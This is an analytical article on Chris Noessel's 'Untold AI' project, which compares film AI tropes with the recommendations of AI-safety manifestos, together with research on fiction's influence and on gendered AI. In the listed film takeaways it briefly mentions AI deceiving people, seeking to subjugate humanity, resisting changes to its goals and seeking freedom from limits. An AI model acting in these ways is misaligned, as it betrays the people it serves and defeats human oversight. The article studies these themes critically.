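# Chris Noessel's "Untold AI": comparing science-fiction stories with AI researchers' concerns

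## Chris Noessel's design work and the question behind Untold AI

Untold AI is a series of blog posts, with a poster, that the interaction designer Chris Noessel published on scifiinterfaces.com in 2018. Noessel made one list of what films and television series imply about artificial intelligence (AI) and another of what AI researchers and institutes were urging people to do about it, then looked for items on each list with no match on the other. In the first post, *Untold AI: The survey*, he stated the question behind the project: "What AI stories aren't we telling (that we should be)?"

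Chris Noessel has been an interaction designer for over thirty years, according to *Chris Noessel*, a biography from his publisher, Rosenfeld Media. Interaction designers decide how people operate a product and how it responds. Noessel was a founding graduate of the Interaction Design Institute Ivrea in Italy, prototyped technologies for Microsoft, designed telehealth devices and spent a decade at a San Francisco agency. He later ran IBM's worldwide guild for designers working on AI.

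In 2012 Noessel and Nathan Shedroff published *Make It So*, a book on what designers can learn from the interfaces in films and television. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, describes the book's research as five years of systematic viewing. Noessel and Shedroff concluded that fictional interfaces can inspire developers, shape what users expect, place a technology in a social setting and suggest new approaches to design. They analysed a large collection of examples but did not test audiences. Untold AI applies the point about expectations to AI as a whole, so Noessel warned regular readers that the series was slightly off-topic for a blog about interfaces.

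He also disclosed that when the series began he had worked for a year and a half on IBM's Watson for Oncology, which he described as a system that reads X-rays to help find tumours. He cited it as an example of everyday AI whose benefits he would like to see in fiction, while acknowledging that it had critics and that he did not speak for IBM. Readers may want to keep in mind that he was helping to build the kind of product he wanted stories to show.

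### Designing Agentive Technology

Noessel's 2017 book, *Designing Agentive Technology*, came out of client work. In the book's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he recalls that after about three similar projects he noticed recurring patterns, looked for a book on them and found none. Two of the examples that set him thinking were his automatic cat feeder and a "robo-investor", software that manages a portfolio for its owner.

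Noessel describes agency as a spectrum. In *Fait Accompli*, the book's second chapter, he starts with a hammer, which is a tool because it stays in the user's hand and attention throughout the task. An ordinary web search is still a tool, since the person asks and the results come straight back. A saved search, however, runs while the person does something else and notifies them when a new match appears. Noessel calls this kind of narrow AI, which does a task on a person's behalf, agentive technology. It monitors a stream of data, such as the time, a thermometer reading or the contents of the web. When a trigger occurs, it applies rules and exceptions to determine whether and how to act. His short definition is "a persistent, background assistant".

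An assistant in the stricter sense helps a person do the task. Assistive software for buying an airline ticket would lay out the options and trade-offs, whereas an agent would monitor fares for weeks and report a suitable one, or even buy it with prior permission. Agents fall between assistants and automation, which is meant to remove the human from the system. Noessel anticipated the objection that a light switch would also count as an agent because it "monitors" the position of its own lever. He granted the philosophical point but replied that the definition is more a productive way to think about a technology than a test for sorting machines. That seems fine for design, but it means that "agentive" systems can differ in their level of risk.

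The chapter list on Rosenfeld Media's *Designing Agentive Technology* page covers an agent's operation, including set-up, smooth running, exceptions, handoff and takeback, and evaluation. The cat feeder is a good test case. Noessel mentions its schedules, refills, jams and pauses; the other details here come from applying his questions to it.

UIE's seminar outline *Understanding the Happy Path of Agentive Technologies* lists what Noessel thinks a designer must handle during set-up, the first stage: explaining what the agent can and cannot do, learning the user's goals, preferences and permissions, and offering a test drive when the stakes are high. The feeder's owner, for example, chooses portions and mealtimes, finds out whether the machine can detect an uneaten meal, and watches it work once or twice before going away for a weekend.

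When the machine runs smoothly, the owner mostly ignores it, apart from refilling it and occasionally changing or pausing the schedule. People also like to "play alongside" an agent. An owner who enjoys feeding the cat needs an easy way to skip the automatic dinner so that the cat isn't fed twice.

Then food sticks in the rotors. An unreported jam during that weekend away could be worse than having no feeder at all, so the machine needs to detect the fault and send an alert that explains the problem and how to fix it. In handoff and takeback, control passes between the agent and a person. A neighbour might feed the cat by hand until someone clears the jam, after which the feeder has to resume at the right meal.

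In *Designing Agentive Technology*, Noessel (2017) cites an estimate by the design researcher Don Norman that a pilot at 25,000 feet has about five minutes to notice a problem, diagnose it and recover. A person in a driverless car may have far less time, and Noessel doubts that anyone with nothing to do could stay ready to take the wheel. He notes that users' attention drifts after ten seconds of waiting for slow software.

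Finally, evaluation has to cover more than the moment of use. Useful measures for the feeder would be missed meals, the cat's health and how often the owner had to step in. A pleasant control panel matters much less than it would on a tool.

Noessel saw risks in agents. In the chapter on utopia and dystopia, he pointed out that most users cannot inspect software, that an agent operates while nobody is looking, and that its detailed model of its user would tempt identity thieves. He also recounted tests from 2008 in which Apple's "random" music shuffle appeared to favour songs from Apple's own store and from certain labels, which Apple denied. The same chapter cites Genevieve Bell, then at Intel, who observed that people predict a new technology will bring either a golden age or a dark one, as they did with electric light, when the truth fell somewhere in between. Untold AI later tested a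 similar suspicion on films.

### Narrow, general and super AI

The series sorts AI into three categories. Narrow AI works within one domain and cannot apply its knowledge to another; Noessel's examples are the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the Nest thermostat and self-driving cars. General AI thinks somewhat as a human does and adapts readily to new domains, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Super AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than general AI or people. Noessel doubted that film or television had ever shown a proper super AI, because the human characters so often outthink the AI, but he thought the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* came close.

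Noessel attached a different risk to each type of AI. Narrow AI, except for autonomous weapons, "gets safer as it gets more intelligent" because it has no motives of its own, though people can misuse it. General AI gets more dangerous as it gets smarter, since it approaches something like sentience and the threshold of superintelligence. Super AI carries the greatest risk. If its makers "seed" it badly, it could wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goals, though a well-seeded one might help with climate change or disease.

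Noessel bases his claim about narrow AI on the nature of the technology and offers no data for it. The claim is plausible for accidents, since a better driverless car should have fewer collisions. It hardly applies to the rigged or intrusive agents in his own book, because greater competence would make them more effective. Even for accidents, his point about drifting attention suggests a drawback, because the human backup gets less practice as the system becomes more reliable.

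The 2017 book only partly fits today's general-purpose agents. In March 2026, Dan Saffer and Nik Martelaro of Carnegie Mellon University, hosts of the podcast *AI and Design*, discussed an update that lets Anthropic's Claude tools operate a computer's screen and mouse much as a person would. Martelaro compared it to his first robot vacuum, which he watched for half an hour and then thought about only when it got stuck. The book's stages of set-up, exceptions and handoff apply well to such a system. So does its attention to permissions, since Claude needs the user's approval before certain actions.

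The book describes an agent with a known data stream, known triggers and a short list of limits. That description fits poorly with software that can attempt almost anything a person does at a computer, because nobody can list in advance what might go wrong. These agents are closer to general AI than to a Roomba by Noessel's criterion, which is how readily a system adapts to new domains, so his reassurance about narrow AI does not cover them.

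Noessel has become more cautious. In the *Frequently Asked Questions* of his 2026 book, *Designing Assistant Technology*, he writes that he is "more worried now than I was then", chiefly about employers who replace workers with AI, and apologises if the notion of agents emboldened them. He also separates "agentic", now a popular word for a kind of back-end architecture, from "agentive", which concerns the front end that users deal with. On the podcast he said he had not let Claude control his computer and would rather have it tell him where to click, so that he learns the steps. The book covers de-skilling and over-reliance, in which people who lose a skill also lose the ability to catch the AI's mistakes. He openly used a language model to help write one chapter, on assistants in an era of general AI.

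### The Juvet workshop

The question about untold stories dates from autumn 2017, when Noessel attended an AI retreat at the Juvet Landscape Hotel in Norway, where the film *Ex Machina* was shot. He proposed a session called "AI Narratives", which drew eight people. They wrote every screen AI they could think of on red sticky notes and grouped the notes by theme. Noessel began a yellow set for the AI community's "Dire Warnings", but even after doubling the session's length, the group ran out of time to compare the two sets. He finished the comparison at home over the following months.

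Noessel took on the project because, he argued, science fiction has an informal and largely unacknowledged role in setting public expectations of AI, and those expectations affect people's attitudes, conversations, behaviour at work and votes. If the stories were repeatedly misleading people, he thought someone should ask the people who make them for different ones. He added that he did not want to turn entertainment into propaganda.

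### Does fiction shape what people think about AI?

For Noessel's premise to hold, films must influence people's ideas about AI, those ideas must influence their attitudes, and those attitudes must influence their conduct. There is less evidence for each successive step.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science or engineering. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Only eight denied that it had influenced them, and seven of them referred to it anyway. One interviewee said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

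When asked to imagine a bad future with AI, the students described vivid scenes of uprisings and machine dictatorship. Their descriptions of good futures were brief and abstract, with better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of positive stories, which is close to Noessel's complaint.

Most of the students, however, thought the films held some truth but exaggerated it, and they expected the worst outcomes to be 100 to 200 years away. The second group, who had used ChatGPT and similar tools, drew less on films and more on experience. The sample was small and limited to educated young people in one city, and asking them to picture a terrible robot future probably prompted some mentions of *The Terminator*. Still, even people who avoid the genre referred to it, which is hard to explain unless its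 plots circulate well beyond their audience.

Pintér, who also co-wrote the interview study, gathers several larger surveys of attitudes. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a national probability sample of 1,541 people in the United States in 2015. Those who watched more science fiction reported more fear of autonomous robots and AI. The association was moderate and held after controlling for demographics. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a representative US sample of 1,000 people from 2013 and found that heavier consumers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just been thinking about the genre. Fans of *The Terminator* and similar franchises were more likely to object than fans of *Star Trek*.

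These associations cannot show whether the films make people wary or wary people choose the films. In another representative US survey, Paul Brewer and colleagues (2022) found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news were more supportive, and fans who often talked about technology were less so. James Bingaman and colleagues (2021) shifted opinions on developing or banning AI by presenting it in a hopeful or a threatening frame, using images that included film stills. Their study measured the effect of a pointed message, which is quite different from the effect of watching a film.

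Scholars may also have blamed fiction too readily. Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews in Britain on subjects such as stem cells and nanotechnology. People often mentioned science fiction, but as a joke, metaphor or illustration, and seldom as a source of fact. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use the genre as an alibi, blaming films for public fears to avoid answering them. Untold AI is somewhat open to this criticism because it uses experts' recommendations to judge what stories should tell.

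Pintér concludes that science fiction does have an influence but that it depends heavily on context, and notes that there are few experiments and no long-term studies. The last step in Noessel's argument has the least support. The review's closest evidence on behaviour at work is a survey of 194 employees by Francesca Zoccarato and colleagues, which found that many did not consider science fiction a legitimate source of ideas at their workplace. No study in the review measured votes. The evidence best supports a weaker version of Noessel's premise, that films give people images of AI. How far those images affect opinion or behaviour remains uncertain.

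To compare films with expert advice, Noessel needed units he could match. A show is any film, television series or single episode in his survey, and a takeaway is what he judged an audience would infer from it about real AI. Actual viewers may draw a milder lesson, since the Budapest students discounted much of what they had seen. A manifesto is his word for a document or book that states what people should do about AI, and an imperative is a recommendation he extracted from one or more manifestos.

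## How Untold AI turned films and manifestos into two comparable lists

Noessel started with the titles on the Juvet group's red notes. He added shows from a Wikipedia list and a few more that had AI as a keyword on IMDb, the film database. The survey in *Untold AI* has 119 entries, from Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) to releases from 2017. He chose the everyday sense of AI over a formal definition, so robots, ships' computers and copied human minds all qualify.

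Noessel left out technology with trivial benefits and almost no risk, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*, which detect whether a person means to walk through them. He also left out comedies, such as *Austin Powers* with its Fembots, because it is hard to tell which parts belong to the joke and which to the fictional world. He applied this rule loosely, since the list includes *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, *Dark Star* and an episode of *Rick & Morty*.

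Each entry covers a whole story, even when it contains several AIs. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* has a murderous AI and some helpful ones, and Noessel thought the contrast between them gave the story its lesson, which was to avoid whatever made the murderous one bad. Long-running series were harder to treat as single stories, and he admitted to cheating a little by reducing *Doctor Who* to the Daleks, for example, and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* to the android Data.

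Franchises get extra weight because each film is a separate entry, as is each episode of the anthology series *Black Mirror*. The list has eight entries from *Black Mirror*, six from *Star Wars*, and five each from *The Terminator* and *Transformers*, which together make up a fifth of the survey. Noessel acknowledged the bias but thought that timing every AI scene would take too long for a hobby blog. He also told readers that blockbusters matter more than obscure films because more people see them, but his tallies weight every entry equally, so they reflect what studios made more closely than what audiences watched.

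### The 35 takeaways

For every show, Noessel asked, "What does this show imply that we should do, right now, about AI?" At Juvet, each sticky note could sit in only one group. In his spreadsheet, a show could have several takeaways and a takeaway could apply to many shows. He dropped groups that implied no course of action, such as "Used to be human". Then he went down the list, using an existing takeaway where one fitted and adding a new one where none did. *Untold AI* ranks the resulting 35 by frequency. The top ten, in paraphrase, are:

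1. AI will serve people usefully
2. Evil people will turn AI to their own ends
3. AI will try to subjugate humanity
4. AI will deceive people, for instance by passing as human
5. AI will form a "special" class of citizen, with its own jobs or accommodations
6. AI will want to be free of servitude or other limits
7. AI will be evil
8. AI will do things that are beyond human ability
9. AI will evolve too fast for people to manage
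10. Sentience or emotions will arise in AI spontaneously

Several ideas that AI researchers discuss a lot rank much lower. "AI will make privacy impossible" is 22nd. "Goal fixity will be a problem", meaning that an AI resists changes to its harmful goals, is 25th, and "AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways" is 26th. "AI will not be able to fool us" is last.

These ranks are based on small numbers of shows. In another *Untold AI* post, Noessel lists twelve shows with the tenth-ranked takeaway, about a tenth of the survey. The 30th-ranked takeaway, "AI will be too human", has two. Tagging a few shows differently could reorder the whole lower part of the list.

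Noessel expected the objection that a story may only describe something that happened once. He imagined D. F. Jones, who wrote the novel behind *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, protesting that only Colossus was a tyrant and other super AIs might be fine. He answered that an author's intent is often unknown and matters little to a film's effect. He argued that audiences "may rightly infer that the AI is representative of its class" unless a character calls it unusual or other AIs in the story behave differently. He therefore took *Demon Seed* to imply that AI will be evil, which he thought was a dumb lesson.

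That is a reasonable rule for a study of public expectations. But Noessel didn't consult audiences, so the takeaways are one experienced viewer's guesses about what other viewers would infer. They also don't quite answer his question about what people should do, because nearly all of them predict what AI will do. For example, "AI will be evil" could be a reason to stop building AI, to regulate it or to build it more carefully.

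### From manifestos to imperatives

For the other list, Noessel looked for documents by groups concerned with the long-range future of AI. He settled on nine:

- the 2008–09 study by the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers
- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised in 2017
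- the institute's page on the benefits of AI
- the institute's open letter on AI, with its list of research priorities
- *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how people might misuse AI and how to prevent it
- the mission statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded
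- Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*
- Stuart Armstrong's book *Smarter Than Us*

In *Untold AI video*, a talk he recorded for a conference in 2020, Noessel asks how well screen AIs match "the science". That term overstates how scientific the nine manifestos are. They contain some technical claims, but they mostly recommend priorities, which depend on values as well as evidence. Three of the nine came from the Future of Life Institute or its conference, and none came from a government or a trade union.

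Noessel recorded each recommendation he found and then checked the other documents for something similar. *Untold AI* describes this as "lossy compression", since it reduces whole books and reports to one-line imperatives. The list has 41 main imperatives and seven narrower ones beneath them, in three groups:

- General imperatives apply for as long as AI exists. They include funding research, keeping AI free from bias, making its reasoning understandable and being able to switch it off.
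- Short-term imperatives include managing the effects on jobs, sharing the benefits fairly and writing good public policy, with liability law and a ban on autonomous weapons as separate items under policy.
- Long-term imperatives mostly matter once general AI exists. They include ensuring human welfare, preventing AI from controlling people economically and avoiding "mind crimes", in which simulated minds suffer.

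### Matching the lists

Before matching the two lists, Noessel dismissed any takeaway that the Future of Life Institute had classed as a myth about AI. He also gave four items a "pass", meaning that he did not mind whether they had a match. Two were takeaways from the films. He thought the manifestos already assumed the most frequent one, "AI will be useful servants", and he considered "AI will be replicable, amplifying any problems" a given. The other two were imperatives from the manifestos. He passed over the imperative to create only beneficial AI because stories can usefully show the dangers, and the need for good design tools because design work is dull to watch on film.

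He then linked each remaining takeaway to every imperative he thought was related. For example, "AI will seek to subjugate us" maps to validity, which he defines as making sure an AI does not do what people do not want it to do, and to goal alignment, which means that a general AI's goals must agree with ours. The spreadsheet showed which takeaways had no linked imperative ("pure fiction") and which imperatives had no linked takeaway ("untold").

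For the poster in July 2018, Noessel added Google's AI Principles, published the month before, and the Juvet Agenda, which came out of the Norwegian retreat. He had left the Agenda out at first because he was one of its main contributors and wanted a more objective result. It had more connections than any other manifesto, and Noessel congratulated the team.

The Agenda also led him to add to both lists the idea that AI will enable or require new models of governance. A "fair number" of the films he had already reviewed fitted this idea, but he noticed it only after reading it in a manifesto. The two lists were therefore less independent than the poster's separate columns suggest, and another document might have led him to find other takeaways in the films.

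### How far to trust the matches

Noessel called the tagging "more of a craft than a science" and the work on the manifestos "not scientific". He alone chose the shows, interpreted them, condensed the manifestos and decided what matched. Without a second coder, nobody can tell how many of the links another careful person would have drawn.

The wording of an imperative affects its chances of matching a story even more. "Validity" is so broad that almost any story in which an AI does harm could match it, while "liability law" matches only a story about who pays when an AI causes damage. An imperative can therefore count as untold because films don't cover the subject or because Noessel worded it narrowly. Public policy, the parent item of liability law, appears among both the seen and the absent imperatives because he found stories relevant to autonomous weapons and privacy but none relevant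 to liability.

Noessel was also inconsistent about what counts as a match. He credits *Colossus* and *Person of Interest* with the takeaway "Multiple AIs balance each other", yet he lists the imperative to research and build super AIs that balance each other as untold. One could defend this, because a story in which rival AIs check each other is not a story about people building them for that purpose. But the same standard would rule out his own example, because a film about an AI tyrant need not show anyone working on validity or goal alignment.

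Three of the four items Noessel passed over reappear in the results. He lists the imperative to create beneficial AI among those he saw in the survey, and design tools among those he did not. He lists replicable AI as pure fiction because, he reasoned, it goes without saying. Passing over design tools was odd in any case, since funding research is hardly more cinematic, yet he kept it in the comparison and counted it as untold.

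A larger problem is that the Future of Life Institute helped to decide both which concerns were important and which ideas were false, so the results partly measure how far films agree with one organisation. This would matter less if Noessel had presented the results as a comparison with a particular school of thought about AI risk.

### What the correlations mean

Noessel also checked which takeaways tend to appear in the same shows, using Pearson correlation coefficients. He described the coefficient as a way to find how often things appear together, and reported the highest as 57%. It is not a percentage of that kind. If *n* is the number of shows, *a* and *b* are the numbers with each takeaway, and *c* is the number with both, the coefficient is

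$$r = \frac{nc - ab}{\sqrt{ab(n-a)(n-b)}}$$

The correlation coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that two takeaways share about as many shows as chance would predict. A pair that shares no shows scores below zero, at about −0.11 if each takeaway has twelve shows.

The two takeaways with the highest score as a pair are "We will use AI to replace people we have lost" and "AI will not be able to fool us", which rank 28th and 35th in frequency. In a survey of 119 shows, two takeaways would score 0.57 if one appeared in a single show and the other appeared in that show and two more. The top result may therefore come from one film or episode. Noessel conceded that his sample was small and suspected that *Black Mirror* alone explained another high score.

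Noessel's lowest score was 0, for "Who controls the drones has the power" and "AI will seek to subjugate us", which he mistakenly read as the only pair that had never appeared together. "AI will be too human" appears in only two shows, both comedies, and they would have to include all 34 other takeaways between them for him to be right. Writers looking for unused combinations, whom he hoped to help, therefore have far more of them than he thought. He also counted 630 combinations, but 35 takeaways make 595 pairs; his figure includes each takeaway paired with itself.

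### Other surveys of fictional AI

Academic studies have sorted fictional AI differently. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, drew on 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
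| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Their sample is more than twice as large as Noessel's and includes works outside film and television. Eight broad categories are easier to apply consistently than 35 narrow ones, but they lose distinctions he needed, such as whether an AI is evil or takes an instruction too literally.

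With Kate Coughlan of the BBC, Cave and Dihal also surveyed 1,078 people online about their categories, weighting the sample to represent the UK population. In *Scary Robots*, they report that 55% had come across the obsolescence story in the media or in conversation, 53% the one about ease and 44% the one about an uprising, but only 13% the one about inhumanity. The stories people knew best were thus about everyday tasks and dependence on machines. Among Noessel's takeaways, however, AI that seeks to subjugate us ranks third, while AI that diminishes us through over-reliance and lost skills ranks only 19th. The comparison is loose, because people also hear about AI from the news and because the survey's wording of obsolescence mixed jobs with relationships. It still suggests that counting films is a poor substitute for asking people what they have heard.

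Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues selected and coded their examples more carefully in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022). Seven members of a Japanese science-fiction writers' association helped them choose 115 fictional AIs. Two experts then rated the AIs on features such as consciousness, learning and human shape. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement). The AIs fell into four clusters: humanlike characters, simple machines, "buddies" such as HAL, and infrastructure such as Skynet, the network in *The Terminator*. All the infrastructure AIs dated from 1970 or later.

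These results neither confirm nor refute Noessel's. Only seven of the 115 AIs first appeared in films, and nearly half of the works came from Japan. When several AIs were alike, Osawa and colleagues preferred the original, whereas Noessel kept the sequels because repetition was what worried him. Two people will also agree more readily on whether a robot has a human shape than on what its story implies about real AI, so a second coder for *Untold AI* might well have produced a much lower kappa.

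The closest academic parallel is *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* by Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023). They took themes for the near future from interviews and a workshop with technologists, writers and other experts, and also led an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) also relied on interviews. The advantage of interviews over manifestos here is that a researcher can ask an expert which stories are missing instead of inferring it from documents written for another purpose.

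### Are the films about AI at all?

Isabella Hermann, of the Technical University of Berlin, objects to using fictional AI as a guide to real AI. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she reads *Ex Machina* as a story about men who feel threatened by intelligent women, and the robot workers of *I, Robot* as slaves whose treatment raises questions about race and exploitation. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), she argues more fully that drama comes first. A film needs a villain, a victim or a hero, so its writers give a machine consciousness and a will of its own, regardless of what engineers can build. She cites one reading in which HAL stands for organisations that cannot admit their faults.

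Hermann thinks literal readings do harm because they draw attention away from governments and companies that use AI to score, manipulate and watch people, as she had already argued in *Terminator won't save us* (2018). She therefore rejects Cave and Dihal's view that stories about intelligent machines should "broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". She thinks science communicators have that duty, but that imposing it on fiction would impoverish the genre's metaphors and give artists a job that belongs to scientists and politicians. The same objection could be made to Noessel's request for different stories.

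Noessel had already answered part of this in May 2018 with his rule about audiences. If viewers generalise from what they see, *Demon Seed* can mislead them whatever its makers meant. Hermann's worry depends on a similar assumption, because literal readings can distract the public only if many people make them. The two differ more over the remedy, since Hermann wants people to read science fiction better and Noessel wants its makers to tell other stories. Her account of the real risks is also somewhat dated, because she treats software that acts on its own as a distraction, and general-purpose agents now do a good deal on their own.

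There is little evidence on whether viewers do generalise. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words for Cave and colleagues, a quarter mentioned robots, as one might expect if films had shaped their picture of AI, but only 14 mentioned fiction.

Hermann's point most undermines takeaways such as "AI will seek liberation from servitude", the sixth most common. Someone might finish *Westworld* with a strong opinion about slavery but none about AI, and Noessel's question doesn't allow that answer. He could have tested his rule fairly easily by asking a few dozen viewers what each show implied and comparing their answers with his tags.

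## What Noessel found screen fiction overplays, and how it genders AI

The takeaways that Noessel could match to no imperative became his list of pure fiction. In *Untold AI* he wrote that if audiences are to think rationally about AI, "we should stop telling these kinds of stories", or at least teach people to recognise them. He announced twelve such takeaways and gave four reasons why scientists might not care about them, but he described only eleven:

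| Noessel's reason | Takeaways | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General AI is a long way off | AI will be regular citizens; AI will be a "special" class of citizen | *Westworld* |
| AI will mostly be what people program it to be | AI will be evil; sentience or emotions will arise spontaneously; AI will want to become human; copying human minds will have unintended effects; AI will be too human; AI will learn to value life | *Tron* |
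| Some stories are really about people | AI will not be able to fool us; humans will willingly copy themselves as AI | *Black Mirror*, "San Junipero" |
| Some things go without saying | AI will be replicable, amplifying any problems | *Enthiran* |

Noessel doesn't name a show for the last reason, but in *Enthiran*, a Tamil film in his survey, a robot builds an army of copies of itself. The missing twelfth takeaway may be "AI will be useful servants", the most common one, since he had given both it and the replication takeaway a "pass". Even without it, three of the survey's ten most common takeaways are pure fiction: the special class of citizen, the evil AI and the accidental sentience.

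Noessel applied the label for several different reasons. He thought the stories about citizenship asked good questions too early. He thought it "kind of true" that AI will be replicable, but a secondary concern, because copies of a beneficial AI do no harm. He considered "AI will not be able to fool us" simply false, and harmful to the scepticism people will need. He described his reasons as educated guesses and invited the manifestos' writers to correct him.

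Noessel's argument rests mainly on the second reason, that the way an AI's makers seed it largely determines what it becomes, so it is not a genie waiting in a bottle. By that reasoning, the master computer in *Tron* is a wasted villain, because it is evil for no reason that anyone could learn to avoid. He understood the appeal of evil AI, since audiences can hate a machine without condemning any nation or ideology. He dated the fashion for it to 1965–85 in one post and to the 1980s–2005 in another, but thought it was over except in the *Terminator* films.

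Noessel was harsher about accidental sentience, mocking the idea that champagne spilled on a keyboard could make a computer take an interest in its owner's love life, as in *Electric Dreams*. He thought the worst idea was "AI will learn to value life", which he illustrated with *Chappie*. It reassures viewers that a dangerous machine will come to love people just by watching them, but its makers would need to build in compatible goals from the start.

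### Robots

Noessel also listed three beliefs that the Future of Life Institute calls myths. Two are that machines can't have goals (a thermostat has one) and that AI can't control humans (people control tigers through intelligence rather than strength). The third, that robots are the main concern, matters most for the survey because about 74% of the AIs in it are robots. Noessel objected that misaligned goals are dangerous with or without a body.

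An earlier *Untold AI* post gives the share as 84%, with virtual AIs in 42% of shows and both kinds in 16%. The 84% is probably a mistake, because those figures total 110% after subtracting the overlap, whereas 74% gives exactly 100% (74 + 42 − 16). If so, the 74% is a share of shows, not of individual AIs.

### Do bad ideas make bad films?

Noessel also averaged the Rotten Tomatoes scores of the shows with each takeaway. A score on that site is the percentage of critics who reviewed a film favourably. The *Untold AI* post on ratings works through accidental sentience, which appears in twelve shows. Two have no score, and the other ten run from 13% for *Stealth* to 75% for *Avengers: Age of Ultron*:

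$$\frac{44+26+47+57+48+36+13+33+51+75}{10} = 43$$

Noessel reports 42%. He warned writers that with a premise near the bottom of the resulting list, the odds of success were against them.

This is very weak evidence about accidental sentience as an idea, because critics reviewed whole films. *Superman III* would probably have been rated poorly whatever its computer's motives. The average also depends heavily on one film, and drops to 39% without *Age of Ultron*. The highest-rated takeaway on the list, at 96%, is "AI will not be able to fool us", which Noessel considered false. "Goal fixity will be a problem" (53%) and "AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways" (52%) are near the bottom, so a producer who followed the ratings would drop them, even though AI researchers take both seriously.

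The pure fiction takeaways score lower as a group. The simple average of Noessel's figures is 58% for the eleven he described and 71% for the other 23 on the list. Part of that gap may come from *Black Mirror*, because he gave every episode the series' overall score, which is very high and raises the scores of takeaways such as "AI will enable mind crimes" (95%).

### How the dismissals have aged

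Noessel wrote in 2018 that the consensus then put general AI a long way off. That is harder to say now that general-purpose agents can attempt much of what people do at a computer.

His argument also relied on the claim that questions about the status of AI would have no concrete relevance "until we are close", which assumes people will be able to tell when they are. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told National Geographic that machine intelligence is developing so unevenly that there may never be a moment when it crosses the threshold.

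"Exploring model welfare" (Anthropic, April 2025) announced research into whether the company's models might have experiences that matter morally. Later that year, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case they have such experiences. One of the two questions behind Noessel's first reason, what people might owe an AI, therefore became practical within seven years. The other, whether an AI could legally run for office, is still about as remote as he thought.

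The claim that AI will mostly be what people program it to be has held up less well. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text, reinforce the responses they prefer, and test the model to see how it behaves; they do not write its behaviour line by line. Noessel's word "seeded" is compatible with this, and he was right that the makers' choices matter, but that doesn't mean the makers get what they intended.

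Developers also cannot simply write good goals into such a model from the start, though Noessel expected they would. If a model comes to value life, it will have learned to do so from human writing and human feedback. That process is very different from the one in *Chappie*, but closer to the takeaway Noessel most disliked than to his alternative.

Stories in which champagne or lightning accidentally makes a machine sentient are still silly. But if a trained model did turn out to have experiences, they would probably have arisen without anyone designing them. That possibility is part of what AI welfare researchers are studying.

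Noessel's remark that most computer scientists were not betting on copied brains still holds, but his example, "Be Right Back", fits today's technology. In it, a company imitates a dead man from his messages and online posts, without a brain scan. In *He, her, they robot*, Hook and Sassine (2026) recount how the influencer Caryn Marjorie made an AI clone of herself in 2023 and quickly backtracked after sexually explicit, threatening chats became the norm. Her experience seems to fit the description "unintended effects".

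Noessel's verdict that AI can fool us has held up best. He argued that an imitation needn't be very good, because people only have to want to believe it or be too busy to check. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that chatbot users "feel like they are encountering fully sentient non-human Others". These users know they are talking to software, so the effect doesn't require a perfect android.

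### Gendered AI

In November 2018 Noessel came across a Twitter thread about the gender of fictional AI. Kathy Baxter observed that most of it is male and that female AI is often subservient or sexualised. Cathy Pearl, a designer of voice interfaces, observed that AI with a body is often female, while male AI is more often disembodied and treated as a peer. To check these observations, Noessel expanded his existing spreadsheet of screen AIs and published the results as *Gendered AI* (2019), a second series on the Sci-fi interfaces blog.

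This time he counted characters instead of shows, 327 in all, from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Upgrade* (2018). A character qualified if its intelligence ran on something non-biological, so he included the robot wives of *The Stepford Wives* (1975) but not the cyborg wives of the 2004 remake, who keep their human brains. He made an exception for the replicants of *Blade Runner* because people manufacture them. As before, he did the tagging alone.

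Since fictional characters rarely discuss their gender, Noessel recorded how each one presents, and *Gendered AI* sorts the gendered characters into three levels:

- Socially gendered characters have only a voice or pronouns to go by. R2-D2 has no human voice and no sex characteristics, but everyone calls it "he".
- Bodily gendered characters also have features such as facial hair or a feminine figure.
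- Biologically gendered characters have sexual organs, usually by implication, like Gigolo Joe in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*.

Overall, for every female character there are about two male characters and 0.75 characters with no gender, multiple genders or a changing gender. The male-to-female ratio is roughly 1:1 for biologically gendered characters, 2:1 for bodily gendered ones and 5:1 for socially gendered ones. The male majority is therefore largest where the choice of gender is most arbitrary.

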